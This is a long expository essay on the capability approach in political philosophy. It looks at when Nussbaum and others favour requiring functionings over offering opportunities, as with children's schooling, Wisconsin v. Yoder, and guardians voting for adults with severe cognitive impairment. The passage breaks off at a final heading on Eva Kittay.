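# When Capability Theorists Aim at Achieved Functionings Instead of Opportunities

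## Why the capability approach normally leaves the choice to the person

The capability approach is a framework in political philosophy and development economics for judging how well people's lives go, and what a just society owes them, by what each person is able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen set out the idea in a 1979 lecture, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. Both hold that governments should give people real opportunities and let each person decide whether to use them. Nussbaum nevertheless thinks that governments should sometimes aim at what people actually do, for example by requiring children to go to school whether or not they want to.

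In his 1979 lecture, Sen criticized measuring equality by what people own or how satisfied they feel. If two people have the same income but one uses a wheelchair, she has to spend part of her income on it, and no amount of spending gets her into buildings without ramps. Asking how satisfied she is may not reveal the problem, because people who live with deprivation often lower their expectations to cope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), since revised by Robeyns and Byskov (2025), builds on this reasoning to claim that well-being is a matter of people's capabilities and functionings.

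### Starving and fasting

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being nourished, voting or being in good health. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, counts even lying peacefully in the grass as a functioning. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning if one chooses to.

Sen's standard illustration compares two people who are going without food. One is starving because there is nothing to eat, and the other is fasting, perhaps for religious reasons. They are equally undernourished, so they share a functioning, but they differ in capability because only the person who is fasting can choose to eat. A government that looked only at nourishment would have the same reason to feed both of them.

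A capability is a real opportunity, not just a formal one. A woman may have a legal right to vote and still lack the capability, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no car, or because men will beat her if she turns up. Nussbaum distinguishes internal from combined capabilities to show where the obstacle lies. Internal capabilities are a person's developed traits and skills, such as being able to read or to argue a political point. Combined capabilities are those skills together with the social, political and economic conditions that allow the person to use them. A country that teaches its citizens to think critically and then jails them for criticising the government has produced the internal capability but blocked the combined one. Nussbaum holds that justice requires combined capabilities.

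She adds that the line between the two is not sharp. People usually acquire an internal capability through some kind of functioning, as when they learn to read by reading, and they may lose it without the chance to practise. She makes this point in passing, but it matters later because it gives someone who cares only about capabilities a reason to care about functioning as well.

### The ten capabilities and the threshold

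Sen has always declined to say which capabilities matter most, preferring to leave that to public discussion. Nussbaum thinks a theory of justice must answer the question, and she lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason (forming one's own idea of a good life and planning for it); affiliation; living in relation to other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. In her view, a just society must bring every citizen above a threshold, an ample minimum level, in each. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another, so a rich and healthy citizen who is not allowed to practise her religion can still complain of injustice.

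Nussbaum doesn't base her list of central capabilities on what people want most. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), she points out that some motorcyclists would pay a lot for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. She still counts the right to vote as a fundamental entitlement and the right to ride without a helmet as trivial.

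All ten entries on Nussbaum's list open with the words "being able to". The health entry, for example, calls for people to be able to have good health, not for them to be healthy. The only sub-entry that begins differently is the half of affiliation on self-respect and freedom from humiliation, which starts with "having". This is also one of the areas where Nussbaum makes an exception to leaving the choice to the person.

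### The reasons for stopping at the opportunity

Nussbaum's main argument is based on respect for people's ability to choose for themselves. A capability includes the freedom to choose, so promoting capabilities gives people more control over their own lives. She sees a "huge moral difference" between a policy that promotes health and one that promotes health capabilities, because only the second honours people's choices about how to live.

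This rests on Nussbaum's view that options have value in themselves, as freedoms. One tradition in economics instead values a set of options by the best use a person can make of it. On that view, a menu with one excellent dish and nine mediocre ones is worth as much as the excellent dish alone, so a diner would lose nothing if the waiter brought that dish without asking. If Nussbaum is right, the diner would lose the freedom to choose, even if the waiter brought the dish she would have picked.

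Her other argument is about pluralism. Citizens of one country hold very different religious and secular views of how to live, and many of them will support a capability but feel violated by a requirement to use it. The American Amish believe that taking part in political life is wrong for them, yet they endorse the right of citizens to vote. Compulsory voting would force them to act against their faith. Believers and unbelievers can both support freedom of worship, but most would oppose a law that required everyone to attend a service. So people can agree on a list of capabilities even if they would never agree on a list of required activities.

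The argument from respect can apply even when the argument from pluralism has little force. If everyone in a country agreed that daily exercise was good, a pluralist would have little reason to object to the state making it compulsory, but the state would still be replacing its citizens' decisions with its own.

Some political philosophers also favour looking at capabilities because they think that once people have the same real opportunities, each person should be responsible for what she makes of them. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, doubts that this argument helps much in practice, because it is often impossible to find out why someone made a decision that left her worse off, and so whether she is responsible for it.

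Nussbaum concedes that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if nobody ever used them and people slept all through life. In that limited way, functioning is the purpose of capability. But her concession concerns a society in which no one ever does anything, and it gives no reason to press any particular person to use a capability. The right to vote, for example, still has a point in a country where millions vote, even if one citizen never does.

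The concession still leaves a tension in the theory. Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, argues that capability theorists waver between incompatible accounts of how functionings and capabilities are related. Their dislike of paternalism draws them towards capabilities, but what Carter calls anti-fetishism, roughly an unwillingness to value opportunities apart from what they are opportunities for, draws them back towards functionings. In his view, only an account that values freedom as such, whatever the options contain, would remove the last traces of paternalism from the approach. Nussbaum is unlikely to accept such an account. Much of her disagreement with Sen is about his treating freedom as a general good, since she thinks some freedoms (to pollute, or to rape one's wife without penalty) are bad in themselves.

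### Functionings as evidence and functionings as the goal

Much of what capability theorists say about functionings is consistent with their focus on opportunities, because they are using functionings as evidence of what people are able to do. Nobody can observe an opportunity directly, but researchers can count how many people voted and infer from a high turnout that people were able to vote. Nussbaum does this with the Indian state of Gujarat, noting that it is hard to proceed otherwise and that a person who is fully capable of voting may stay at home. Sen mostly uses functionings this way too, since they are almost always easier to measure than opportunities.

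Inferring people's capabilities from what they achieve can go wrong. When two groups differ in what they achieve, Robeyns suggests treating the gap as a gap in capabilities unless someone can give a plausible reason why members of one group would systematically choose differently. Hick and Burchardt, whom she quotes, sort cases by how safe the inference is. Nobody chooses to be assaulted, so assault figures are fairly direct evidence about capability. Other outcomes may reflect tastes, so a researcher may need further evidence. Sen has also proposed a measure he calls refined functioning, which describes what a person does together with the alternatives she had. Fasting is then recorded as going hungry when one could eat, which distinguishes it from starving.

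Making a functioning the goal is different from using it to measure capability. A survey official who records a man as deprived and then learns that he is fasting corrects the record and has no further reason to act. An official whose goal is that everyone be nourished still has a reason to get him to eat. The exceptions that Nussbaum and others defend all make a functioning the goal.

Robeyns doesn't think goals of this sort need to count as exceptions. Nussbaum builds the preference for capabilities into the definition of the approach, which Robeyns considers a mistake. She thinks the choice between capabilities, functionings or a mixture depends on what a theory is for and what other principles it includes. Her example is a generous welfare state that requires residents to learn the main local language, on the ground that people who share in the benefits should do what is needed to keep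 the system working. Even so, she would distinguish a resident who could learn the language and doesn't from one who can't.

### Paternalism, perfectionism and degrees of pressure

The usual objection to making a functioning the goal is that it is paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as one party interfering with another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, only because it believes this will make the other better off or otherwise serve the other's good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety is a clear example.

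Soft paternalism permits interfering with a person's choice only when the choice is not substantially voluntary, or until it is known whether it is. Hard paternalism permits overriding the voluntary choice of a competent person. The usual example comes from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody present can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back until it was clear whether he knew about the damage, then let him cross if he knew and still wanted to. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then.

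Interference also comes in degrees. The mildest form is information, such as printed warnings or published advice. Next come what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call nudges, which change how options appear without removing any. For example, a cafeteria puts the salad at eye level, or an employer enrols staff in a pension plan that they can easily leave. (Sunstein counts information as a nudge too.) Incentives such as a tax on cigarettes interfere more, by making an option more expensive, and compulsion interferes most. A health ministry that prints a leaflet about healthy eating in the hope that people will become healthier has a functioning as its goal, but it hardly interferes with anyone's liberty and is not being paternalistic. The objection becomes stronger as the pressure increases.

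Pluralists also object to perfectionism, the view that the state may act on a judgment about which ways of living are good, even when no one is coerced. A government that paid churches to attract more worshippers would coerce no one, but it would be taking a side on religion. A policy can also be paternalistic without being perfectionist. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience but forgets to buckle up, a seat-belt law overrides her conduct for the sake of her own aims, and the state passes no judgment on how she should live. Compulsory voting may not be paternalistic at all, since its defenders may want it for the sake of elections rather than the voter's benefit, but the Amish would still object to it. Nussbaum's argument from respect applies mainly to paternalism and her argument from pluralism mainly to perfectionism, so an exception may be compatible with one argument but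 not the other.

Nussbaum's list could itself be called perfectionist, since it ranks some freedoms above others. She replies that the list is a partial moral conception, which people with very different religions and philosophies can each endorse for political purposes. Critics have disputed this. But her reply relies heavily on the fact that the list covers only opportunities, and it becomes harder to defend with every functioning that a government makes a requirement.

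Nussbaum and others still make some exceptions to leaving the choice to the person. Nussbaum defends compulsory education for children. She wants adults with severe cognitive impairment to have the same capabilities as everyone else, exercised where necessary through a guardian or other surrogate. The philosopher Richard Arneson would let government make people take up healthy lifestyles. Nussbaum and Sen reject this, though Nussbaum accepts reasonable safety rules. She would not let a government offer its citizens the option of being humiliated. Other possible exceptions include choices that appear to destroy capabilities, such as taking hard drugs or contracting into slavery. There is also a dispute over whether voting should be a duty.

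## Children and compulsory schooling

Nussbaum generally leaves people to choose whether to exercise a capability, but she makes her widest exception for children. She supports compulsory schooling, compulsory health care and an age of consent for sex, and in each case she wants the child to have the functioning whether or not the child would choose it.

Nussbaum has defended the exception for children in three books, and her reasons vary. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she argues that people often can't have a capability as adults unless they exercised the function as children, so a state that wants capable adults has to require some functionings of children. She applies this to primary and secondary schooling, and to children's health, emotional well-being, bodily integrity and dignity. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she gives two reasons, the child's "cognitive immaturity"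 and the importance of the functioning for adult capabilities. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she gives the exception one sentence, which defends compulsory education as "a necessary prelude to adult capability" without mentioning immaturity.

She probably left immaturity out for brevity, but immaturity and the need for practice are separate arguments that justify requiring different things of different children. The argument from immaturity is that a small child doesn't understand what she is choosing between, so overruling her isn't disrespectful in the way that overruling an adult is. Even a soft paternalist can accept this. The argument from practice is that people develop some capabilities only by practicing them, and someone who doesn't practice them in childhood may never develop them.

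### Feeding a baby and teaching a child to read

Parents should make sure a baby is actually nourished, not just give him the opportunity to be, and his immaturity is enough to explain why. Early malnutrition can do lasting damage, so feeding him also protects his capabilities as an adult, but his parents would owe him food even if it didn't. If he had an illness that would kill him before he was two, he would never have any adult capabilities, and it would still be a terrible wrong to stop feeding him.

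In an essay in *The Quality of Life* (1993), a collection that Nussbaum and Sen edited, the philosopher G. A. Cohen used the example of a baby to make a more general complaint about capabilities. He pointed out that food benefits a baby who exercises no ability at all. Cohen thought that Sen had failed to distinguish between two effects of goods, which enable people to act and also improve their condition directly. He coined the word "midfare" for everything that goods do for a person, apart from how satisfied the person feels about it, and he treated capability as only one part of midfare. Adults get direct benefits too, as when a health department kills malaria-carrying mosquitoes and residents are better off without having done anything.

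Sen replied that eliminating malaria does give people more freedom, because it lets them live the way they would choose to live. That is a fair answer for adults, who have views about malaria, but it works less well for a baby, who has no views about food and whose "choice" could only be a guess about what an older person would want on his behalf. Nussbaum, answering an unnamed critic who thinks functionings sound too "muscular", says that they needn't be active and that enjoying good health is one. So a baby's being nourished can count as a functioning, though not as a capability, because the baby has no choice in the matter. Capability theorists therefore have to care about some functionings directly in cases like Cohen's baby, at least at the start of life.

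A child's immaturity doesn't explain why he has to learn to read. A ten-year-old boy who can't read might weigh consequences as well as most adults, but he would still need practice to learn. Adults can often do things for a child that he can't do himself, and the boy's parents could read him every letter and label he needed. He would get all the information, but without practice he still wouldn't be able to read at thirty.

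The same boy shows the limit of the argument from practice. If his parents explain all this to him, he will probably agree to read, and nobody will have to force him. If he understands and still refuses, the argument gives his parents a reason to want him to read, but it doesn't show that they are entitled to make him. With an ordinary ten-year-old, that entitlement comes from his immaturity, since he doesn't grasp how illiteracy would harm him and so his refusal carries less weight. Compulsory schooling therefore usually needs the argument from practice to explain why the goal is the child's own reading, and the argument from immaturity to explain why adults may insist on it.

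Other items on Nussbaum's list need no practice. A vaccination works whether or not the child actively takes part. An age of consent requires no activity from the child, and Nussbaum includes it because it protects children's bodily integrity "whether they like it or not".

### Skills that fade in adults

In *Capability Paternalism* (2014), the philosopher Rutger Claassen uses the term "capability training" for cases where a government requires a functioning because people can develop or keep the capability only by practicing it. He argues that this reason also applies to adults, because skills fade without use.

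A woman might leave school able to read, spend twenty years in jobs that never require it, and then be unable to follow a letter from the tax office. She would then have fallen below Nussbaum's threshold in something basic. The government that made her practise reading at eight seems to have the same reason to make her practise at forty. Much the same is true of arithmetic, a second language, physical fitness and the ability to follow a political argument.

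Nussbaum's remark about losing internal capabilities applies only to people who have no chance to use them. The woman in the example had libraries and newspapers within reach but didn't use them. Claassen's argument applies to her too, and it is hard to deny that people lose skills by not using them.

The argument from practice gives a reason at any age for wanting people to use their skills, but it doesn't by itself justify compulsory reading lessons for adults. An adult can usually relearn a skill, so a government can secure the opportunity by keeping evening classes open and free, without requiring anyone to attend. More importantly, the argument from immaturity, which helps justify compelling children, doesn't apply to adults. If an adult knew that her reading would get worse and let it happen, she made a choice about her own life, and respect for choice was Nussbaum's main reason for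 stopping at capabilities.

Claassen still thinks that capability theorists should be uneasy. He warns that some of Nussbaum's exceptions tend to grow until requiring functionings is no longer exceptional. How far they grow depends partly on how high the threshold is and on how far a theory holds people responsible for their choices. Few adults would fall below a low threshold through lack of practice, but Nussbaum wants an ample one.

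### Justice for children as achieved functionings

Schweiger and Graf (2015), in *Social Justice for Children*, quote Nussbaum's passages from 2000 and 2006 with approval and then go further than she does. They argue that, as a matter of justice, society owes young children achieved functionings but owes adults capabilities, and that the state shouldn't impose functionings on adults who don't want them. As children mature, capabilities matter more and eventually replace functionings as what society owes them.

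On this view, functionings are the normal goal for children, and each child has a claim to reach a threshold in every important one. A city that offers adults free dental check-ups has arguably done its part even if some never go, but it would be absurd to say the same if it offered check-ups to six-year-olds and let them decide.

One of their reasons is that options are worth less to small children. Offering a toddler a dozen possibilities doesn't make her freer in any way that matters to her, and having to decide may be a burden. Children also develop quickly and have only one chance to grow up, and a distortion early in life can affect their health, confidence and relationships for decades. Finally, children are unusually dependent on other people. If their parents lose their jobs, they can't replace the income, and if their parents neglect them, they often can't get help.

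Schweiger and Graf also argue that adults would probably blame their parents and government for having let them quit school at seven, live on junk food or skip the dentist. This is a good argument about seven-year-olds, but it is weaker for a sixteen-year-old who left school to work and may later think the decision was hers to make. Some adults also resent what their parents forced on them, so not all such complaints support compulsion.

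The difference from Nussbaum's argument about adult capability is clearest in what they say about childhood itself. They distinguish a child's well-being, meaning how her life is going now, from her well-becoming, meaning how it is likely to go later, and they think justice covers both. A school that made its pupils wretched for ten years and turned out highly capable adults would have wronged them. If the only reason for requiring functionings in children were to produce capable adults, it would be hard to say why. (Nussbaum also insists on children's emotional well-being and dignity, so she would object to the school too, but she needs more than the argument from practice to do it.)

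The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call a functioning fertile if it tends to improve other parts of a person's life, and a disadvantage corrosive if it tends to damage them. Health is probably a fertile functioning, because a healthy child learns and plays more easily. Wolff and de-Shalit want social policy to ensure that people actually achieve fertile functionings. This is controversial for adults, but Schweiger and Graf think the case is clearer for children. Which functionings are fertile is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from place to place.

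They don't give an age at which the goal should change from functionings to capabilities. They note that a two-year-old differs more in ability from a twelve-year-old than a twenty-five-year-old does from a fifty-five-year-old. They think that treating an adolescent like a toddler humiliates her, and they concede that some older children may be no worse at making their own choices than many adults whom the law allows to make theirs. Their view is therefore clearest about small children and least clear about teenagers, who are most likely to object.

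### Practice in choosing

Hart and Brando (2018), in *A capability approach to children's well-being, agency and participatory rights in education*, are more reluctant to put functionings first. They start from Sen's distinction between a person's well-being and her agency, which is her pursuit of goals she values, whether or not they benefit her. A girl who gives up her evenings to nurse her sick father may be worse off and still achieve something that matters to her. They think children have a claim to freedom and achievement in both well-being and agency.

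Hart and Brando use the example of a school cafeteria, which can offer healthy food or make sure that pupils eat it. Adults tend to assume that the more freedom pupils have, the worse they will eat. Hart and Brando think this assumption rests on preconceptions about what children can manage, and they want schools to look for ways of protecting children's health that also teach them to choose. They still think an adult can justifiably stop a three-year-old from wearing summer clothes in the snow, but they would be more willing to defer to a teenager.

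Some of Hart and Brando's evidence for children's competence is weak. They cite a twelve-year-old who swam the English Channel and a sixteen-year-old glider pilot, but these children are too exceptional to show what most children their age can do. Their figures on care work are more useful because they involve ordinary children. In Britain, about one young person in twenty does a substantial amount of caring for an ill or disabled relative. In sub-Saharan Africa, many orphans run households. These children can clearly take on adult responsibilities, but the orphans often leave school to do so, so their competence doesn't show that the arrangement is good for them. Hart and Brando accept that children may not understand what they will lose by a choice, and they warn against treating children as competent regardless of age.

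The strongest argument for giving children more say is a version of the argument from practice, which Nussbaum herself makes with the legal scholar Rosalind Dixon. Their *Children's Rights and a Capabilities Approach* (2012) holds that children should have as much freedom to decide as their actual or potential capacity for reasoned choice allows. For adolescents, that may include choices about religion, sex and custody. Younger children should make some decisions too, because they need to practise thinking and deciding within safe limits. Dixon and Nussbaum take this from the legal scholar Emily Buss, who argues that teenagers sometimes need rights before they are ready for them, so that they can learn to use them.

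If children need practice to learn to read, they surely also need practice to learn to make decisions, and practical reason is one of the ten central capabilities. Parents who decide everything for their daughter until she is eighteen may keep her healthy and well educated, but she will start adult life with little experience of making her own decisions. So the argument that justifies compulsory schooling also limits how much adults should compel children to do. A cafeteria that lets pupils choose among several reasonably healthy lunches gives them some practice at little risk.

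Working out what practice requires can be difficult. Dixon and Nussbaum discuss whether countries should make children wait for the vote. Waiting might teach children that voting is serious and requires mature judgment, or it might put them off politics at the age when their habits are forming. Dixon and Nussbaum conclude only that a democracy may sometimes legitimately make children wait.

Hart and Brando therefore disagree with Schweiger and Graf less than they first seem to. Both pairs think that children's freedom should grow with their abilities. Schweiger and Graf think that freedom matters less to children until they reach a certain stage, whereas Hart and Brando think that it is already fundamental and that using it helps children develop. This disagreement is partly factual, so it would help to know whether children who choose their own lunches eat worse now, and whether they eat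 better later.

### Amish teenagers and high school

The examples so far involve adults who disagree with a child about what is good for her, but *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1972, was a disagreement among adults. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen, and it prosecuted three fathers who refused to send theirs, aged fourteen and fifteen, after the eighth grade. According to the Federalist Society, Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller were Old Order Amish and Adin Yutzy belonged to the Conservative Amish Mennonite Church.

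The Amish did not object to the first eight grades, because they wanted their children to be able to read the Bible, farm well, be good citizens and deal with outsiders when necessary. But they believed that high school would expose teenagers to worldly values just as they were growing into the Amish community. *The Accommodation Regime*, a textbook chapter on religious freedom, includes the part of the Court's opinion that describes these beliefs. The Court ruled for the fathers because it found that high school placed an unusual and substantial burden on their religion. The ruling left compulsory high school in place for nearly everyone else.

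American courts have been much less accommodating about medicine. Dixon and Nussbaum note that an adult Jehovah's Witness may sometimes lawfully refuse a blood transfusion, but courts have not let parents refuse one for a dying child. As they present it, the capability approach supports such limits because it treats each person as an end, so a parent's religious freedom doesn't include a right to undermine a child's central capabilities. The question in *Yoder* is then whether leaving school at fourteen undermines a central capability.

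The argument from practice has mixed implications here. The children could already read, write and do arithmetic, so they didn't need high school to learn those skills, but they might still have lacked preparation for a life outside the community. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result, observed that some Amish children might want to become ballet dancers or computer programmers and would need formal schooling to do so. The majority thought that Amish teenagers who left would manage, because their families had taught them practical skills and good working habits.

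Nussbaum's criticism concerns that last point. She and Dixon write that one clear problem with the case is that the opinions didn't discuss the job prospects of girls. After leaving school, Amish boys learn farming and carpentry, which they can use anywhere. Girls learn only household management. Dixon and Nussbaum cite *Women and Human Development* for this, so Nussbaum had noticed it by 2000. They stop short of saying that the Court should have ruled the other way, but their point makes the argument from practice considerably stronger for a fourteen-year-old girl than for her brother. (They also doubt whether American homeschooling, with almost no oversight, gives children what they need to become capable citizens.)

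Later critics worried about boys as well. The economist William Fischel argued that the decision had "frozen them in place" and made it harder for young Amish people to earn a living in a more complex economy, according to Dartmouth's *Professor William Fischel Discusses Amish Educational System Modern Society* (2012). Raley (2011), in *Yoder Revisited*, estimated that the decision had denied a high school education to tens of thousands of people and argued that the courts should overturn it. Johnson-Weiner (2015), in *Old Order Amish Education*, found that the Amish now live differently from how the justices imagined. If carpentry and farming no longer support as many people as they did in 1972, the Court's confidence about boys looks less justified too.

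Nussbaum asks for real opportunities, and a legal right to leave the Amish community isn't one if a woman who leaves can't support herself. Requiring two more years of school would be meant to secure that opportunity, whether or not she ever used it. So it isn't enough for a defender of the ruling to reply that most Amish children want to stay and that nobody needs a diploma to be Amish. A better reply is that being able to live as Amish is also a real opportunity, and one that many of these children value. If high school drew away so many teenagers that the community couldn't survive, those who wanted an Amish life would lose it. How likely that was is a factual question, and the Court largely accepted the Amish view of it.

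The argument from immaturity is weaker at fourteen than at four. A fourteen-year-old can usually explain what she wants and why, and Schweiger and Graf allow that some adolescents choose as well as adults. But she may have known only one way of life, and her parents' opinion isn't evidence of hers. In Wisconsin v. Yoder, Justice William O. Douglas objected that the Court had let the fathers' wishes settle the matter. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that her own religious beliefs were against high school. Douglas agreed with the result in her father's case and dissented in the other two, because he thought the courts should hear from the children first. This fits the argument from immaturity, since a fourteen-year-old's view should count for something and the courts can't weigh it without finding out what it is.

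Even if Frieda Yoder's choice was fully her own, the argument from practice would still give a reason for her to learn something she could earn a living from elsewhere. She wouldn't necessarily have to learn it in a high school. Before the trial, the Amish had proposed a compromise modelled on one in Pennsylvania, under which teenagers would attend an Amish vocational school for a few hours a week and otherwise work at home or on the farm. Wisconsin's school superintendent rejected it because he didn't think it would be equivalent to ordinary schooling. The plan would have kept the teenagers among their own people, but the girls would still have spent most of the week on housework.

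## Adults with severe cognitive impairment and the role of guardians

Most children outgrow the immaturity that justifies overruling them, but Sesha Kittay, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, will not. In *Beyond the Social Contract*, Nussbaum (2004) describes her as an affectionate woman in her late twenties who loves music and pretty dresses and hugs her parents. She has cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability, and she will never walk, talk or read. Other people have to dress, wash and feed her, and she can't tell them where it hurts when she is ill.

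Nussbaum discusses her alongside Jamie Bérubé, who has Down syndrome and is the son of the literary critics Michael Bérubé and Janet Lyon. As a newborn he was fed through a tube in his nose. By age three he was in a regular preschool class, with therapists helping him to speak, sign and move. Nussbaum expected him to hold a job one day and live partly on his own, though he would need his parents more than most people do.

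Nussbaum uses both of them to criticise social contract theories, especially John Rawls's, which derive principles of justice from an imagined agreement among rational people of roughly equal power. Someone like Sesha can't take part in that agreement, so these theories address her needs only after society's basic institutions are settled. But Nussbaum's own theory emphasises choice, so it also has to explain what a society owes to someone who can make very few choices.

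### One list for everyone

In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum refuses to draw up a shorter list of capabilities for people with severe impairments or to set them a lower threshold. One of her reasons is practical. If schools could aim lower for everyone with Down syndrome, they would have an excuse to stop teaching a child with the condition, such as Jamie, as soon as it became difficult or expensive. She also thinks a separate list would treat him as an example of a type rather than as a particular child.

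Jamie's later life supports the practical reason. The philosopher Peter Singer wrote in 1994 that parents couldn't expect a child with Down syndrome to learn a foreign language or to appreciate science fiction. Bérubé reports in *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008) that Jamie had become a science fiction fan and could charm the staff at French cheese counters by ordering goat's cheese in French. Bérubé had underestimated him too, once writing that Jamie would never be able to tell early Beatles songs from late ones. Jamie had unusually good support, so he may not be typical. But Nussbaum needs only the claim that low expectations are often wrong, and that nobody can tell in advance for whom.

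The single list is harder to defend in Sesha's case. No amount of teaching will enable her to plan her life or take part in politics, and judging her life by a list she can't complete seems to make it a failure, even though she enjoys much of it. Nussbaum replies that if doctors could give Sesha the missing abilities, they should, because it is good for a human being to have them. That is hard to deny, but it leaves Sesha with a claim to things that nobody can give her. Nussbaum's solution is for society to give Sesha as many of the capabilities as it can directly, and for a guardian to exercise the others on her behalf.

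### Choosing for someone and providing for her

Nussbaum would limit the choices guardians can make. A guardian can decide on Sesha's behalf whether to sell her shares, but nobody should have the option of leaving her unfed. An adult may fast for religious reasons, but a guardian who shared those beliefs couldn't decide that Sesha should fast. In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum says that some people with mental impairments can't make choices about their health care, consent to sex or judge how risky a job is. She considers the functioning itself an appropriate goal in those areas, but wants people to choose for themselves where they can.

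A guardian's choice can have much the same result as a required functioning. Guardians normally have to act in the person's interests, so if one option is clearly best for Sesha, her guardian has to take it, and she ends up with that functioning just as she would if the government had required it. If several options are about equally good, the guardian has a real choice, but Sesha still doesn't. She gets the benefits that choices usually bring and someone who is accountable for how she fares, but not the freedom to decide, which was Nussbaum's main reason for caring about capabilities.

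The argument from practice, which helped to justify making children read, hardly applies to Sesha. In Jamie's case, it supports leaving him as many decisions as possible, because he will get better at making decisions only by making them.

### A guardian's vote

Nussbaum's most disputed proposal, made in "The Capabilities of People with Cognitive Disabilities" (2009), is that guardians should vote for people who can't form a political view. Her paper separates three kinds of case, which Khorasanee and Carter set out in *Supported Voting*. People in the first group, such as those who read poorly or have severe anxiety, could vote already if stigma or badly designed polling stations didn't prevent them. Those in the second have political views that only a few trusted people can understand, so they need someone to pass on their choice. Those in the third can't form or communicate a view at all,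 and a guardian would vote as she judged best for them. Nussbaum would also have guardians serve on juries in their place.

Nussbaum argues that unless guardians can vote on behalf of adults with severe cognitive impairment, these citizens "do not count", because nobody weighs their interests. She adds that any reason for excluding them would also exclude people who vote as they are told or know nothing about the candidates, and democracies let those people vote.

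The proposal wouldn't give Sesha a functioning, since the voting wouldn't involve her, or a capability, since she could decide neither to vote nor to stay at home. She might gain equal weight for her interests and a public sign that she is as much a citizen as anyone else. But Khorasanee and Carter point out that a single vote in a mass democracy has almost no effect on the result. A well-funded advocate would do far more for her interests. So the case for the proposal depends mostly on equal standing, and its critics deny that a guardian's vote can provide it.

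### Whether one person can cast another's vote

Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, accept that help with voting is valuable for most people with cognitive disabilities. They object to it only for people who lack self-awareness and can't reason about what to do, a group that may or may not include Sesha. They argue that a vote is a decision based on a judgment, so a vote cast for a disabled person isn't hers unless she guides or endorses it. Similarly, moving a person's arm in a way she enjoys isn't helping her to move it. On this view, Nussbaum's comparison with ignorant voters fails because these citizens can't vote even badly.

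They also point out that the right to vote includes the right to vote foolishly. A guardian who must protect his client's interests can't vote for a charming candidate who would harm her, and it isn't clear that he could choose not to vote, as many citizens do.

Wasserman and McMahan's objection is strongest against surrogate jurors. Jurors swear to set their own interests aside, so a guardian would have no interests to represent and would just be a different juror. Nussbaum concedes that bringing the disabled person into the jury room would be pointless, but she thinks it matters that the person's name is in the pool and that she has an equal chance to serve. But the disabled person has only an equal chance of being summoned. Wasserman and McMahan think it would be more respectful to excuse her and call the next person on the list, which seems right.

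Nussbaum has a better reply about voting, which is to concede that Sesha wouldn't be casting the vote but deny that Sesha needs to. If Sesha's guardian sells a house that Sesha inherited, the money is Sesha's even though she didn't decide to sell. A vote could belong to her in the same way, with someone else under a duty to use it for her. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey propose something close to this, with trustees representing people who can't assess their own interests, though they describe it as excluding those people from the right to vote and accept that this carries some stigma.

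That reply answers the charge of incoherence, but it means that Sesha is represented and doesn't exercise a political capability. Votes also still differ from houses, because a vote is a small share of power over other people, who therefore have some standing to ask whose judgment is behind it.

Wasserman and McMahan also object that Nussbaum is inconsistent. No country gives children surrogate voters, although a twelve-year-old understands much more about politics than the adults in question, and hardly anyone thinks this insults children. They conclude that human dignity doesn't entail a right to vote. The best reply is that everyone starts out as a child, so a voting age ranks no group of citizens below another, whereas a rule against people like Sesha would exclude them for life. Wasserman and McMahan are right that promising a thirty-year-old the vote at fifty wouldn't satisfy her rights,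 but a country that made everyone wait until fifty would be treating all its citizens equally badly. The reply protects Nussbaum's argument about standing but doesn't help her argument about interests, because children's interests go uncounted for eighteen years.

Wasserman and McMahan also ask why wolves shouldn't have surrogates to vote against politicians who favour shooting them from helicopters. Nussbaum can't just dismiss this question, since she thinks animals have claims of justice too. She could reply that only citizens vote and wolves aren't citizens. Wasserman and McMahan would then ask what makes Sesha a citizen in the relevant sense, and they regard "human dignity" as a placeholder until someone explains what it rests on.

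### Helping someone to vote

Khorasanee and Carter criticise the proposal from the opposite direction. They want people with serious cognitive impairments to vote, but they think guardianship is too paternalistic a way to arrange it. A guardian might support the party that promises more money for disability services, prefer tax cuts because she expects everyone to gain from growth, or vote for her own favourite twice. Even a perfectly wise monarch who gave every subject's interests equal weight would leave them unequal to him, because he would make all the decisions.

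One proposal is for an aide to work out with the person what she cares about and build a political preference from it. The aide shouldn't be the person's carer, because carers have to put her welfare first, while an aide may have to help her reach a choice that the aide thinks is bad for her. The person may also hide her opinions from someone she depends on. The aide would keep notes and video recordings, and other aides would make spot checks.

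Wasserman and McMahan had already criticised a similar idea by comparing it to tailoring, where the suit is the tailor's work however well it fits. Khorasanee and Carter reply that the customer chooses the cloth and the buttons, and that a vote tailored to a person still shows respect for that person. This is convincing for a man with Alzheimer's disease who has firm values but forgets which candidate promised what, since his aide can keep reminding him. It is much less convincing for a woman whose known preferences are for music and animals, because her aide has to infer a political party from these and another aide might choose a different one.

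In *Supported Decision-Making*, a paper on medical decisions, McCarthy and Howard reject the idea that a helper can be merely an extension of the patient's will, and they describe support as collaboration. That seems more accurate, and a helper who knows that she is contributing something is more likely to watch her own influence. Khorasanee and Carter accept that some people can't respond to an aide at all, and that Nussbaum's guardians may be appropriate for those people. Their proposal and Nussbaum's therefore conflict mainly over people who can respond a little.

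### Eva Kittay on care

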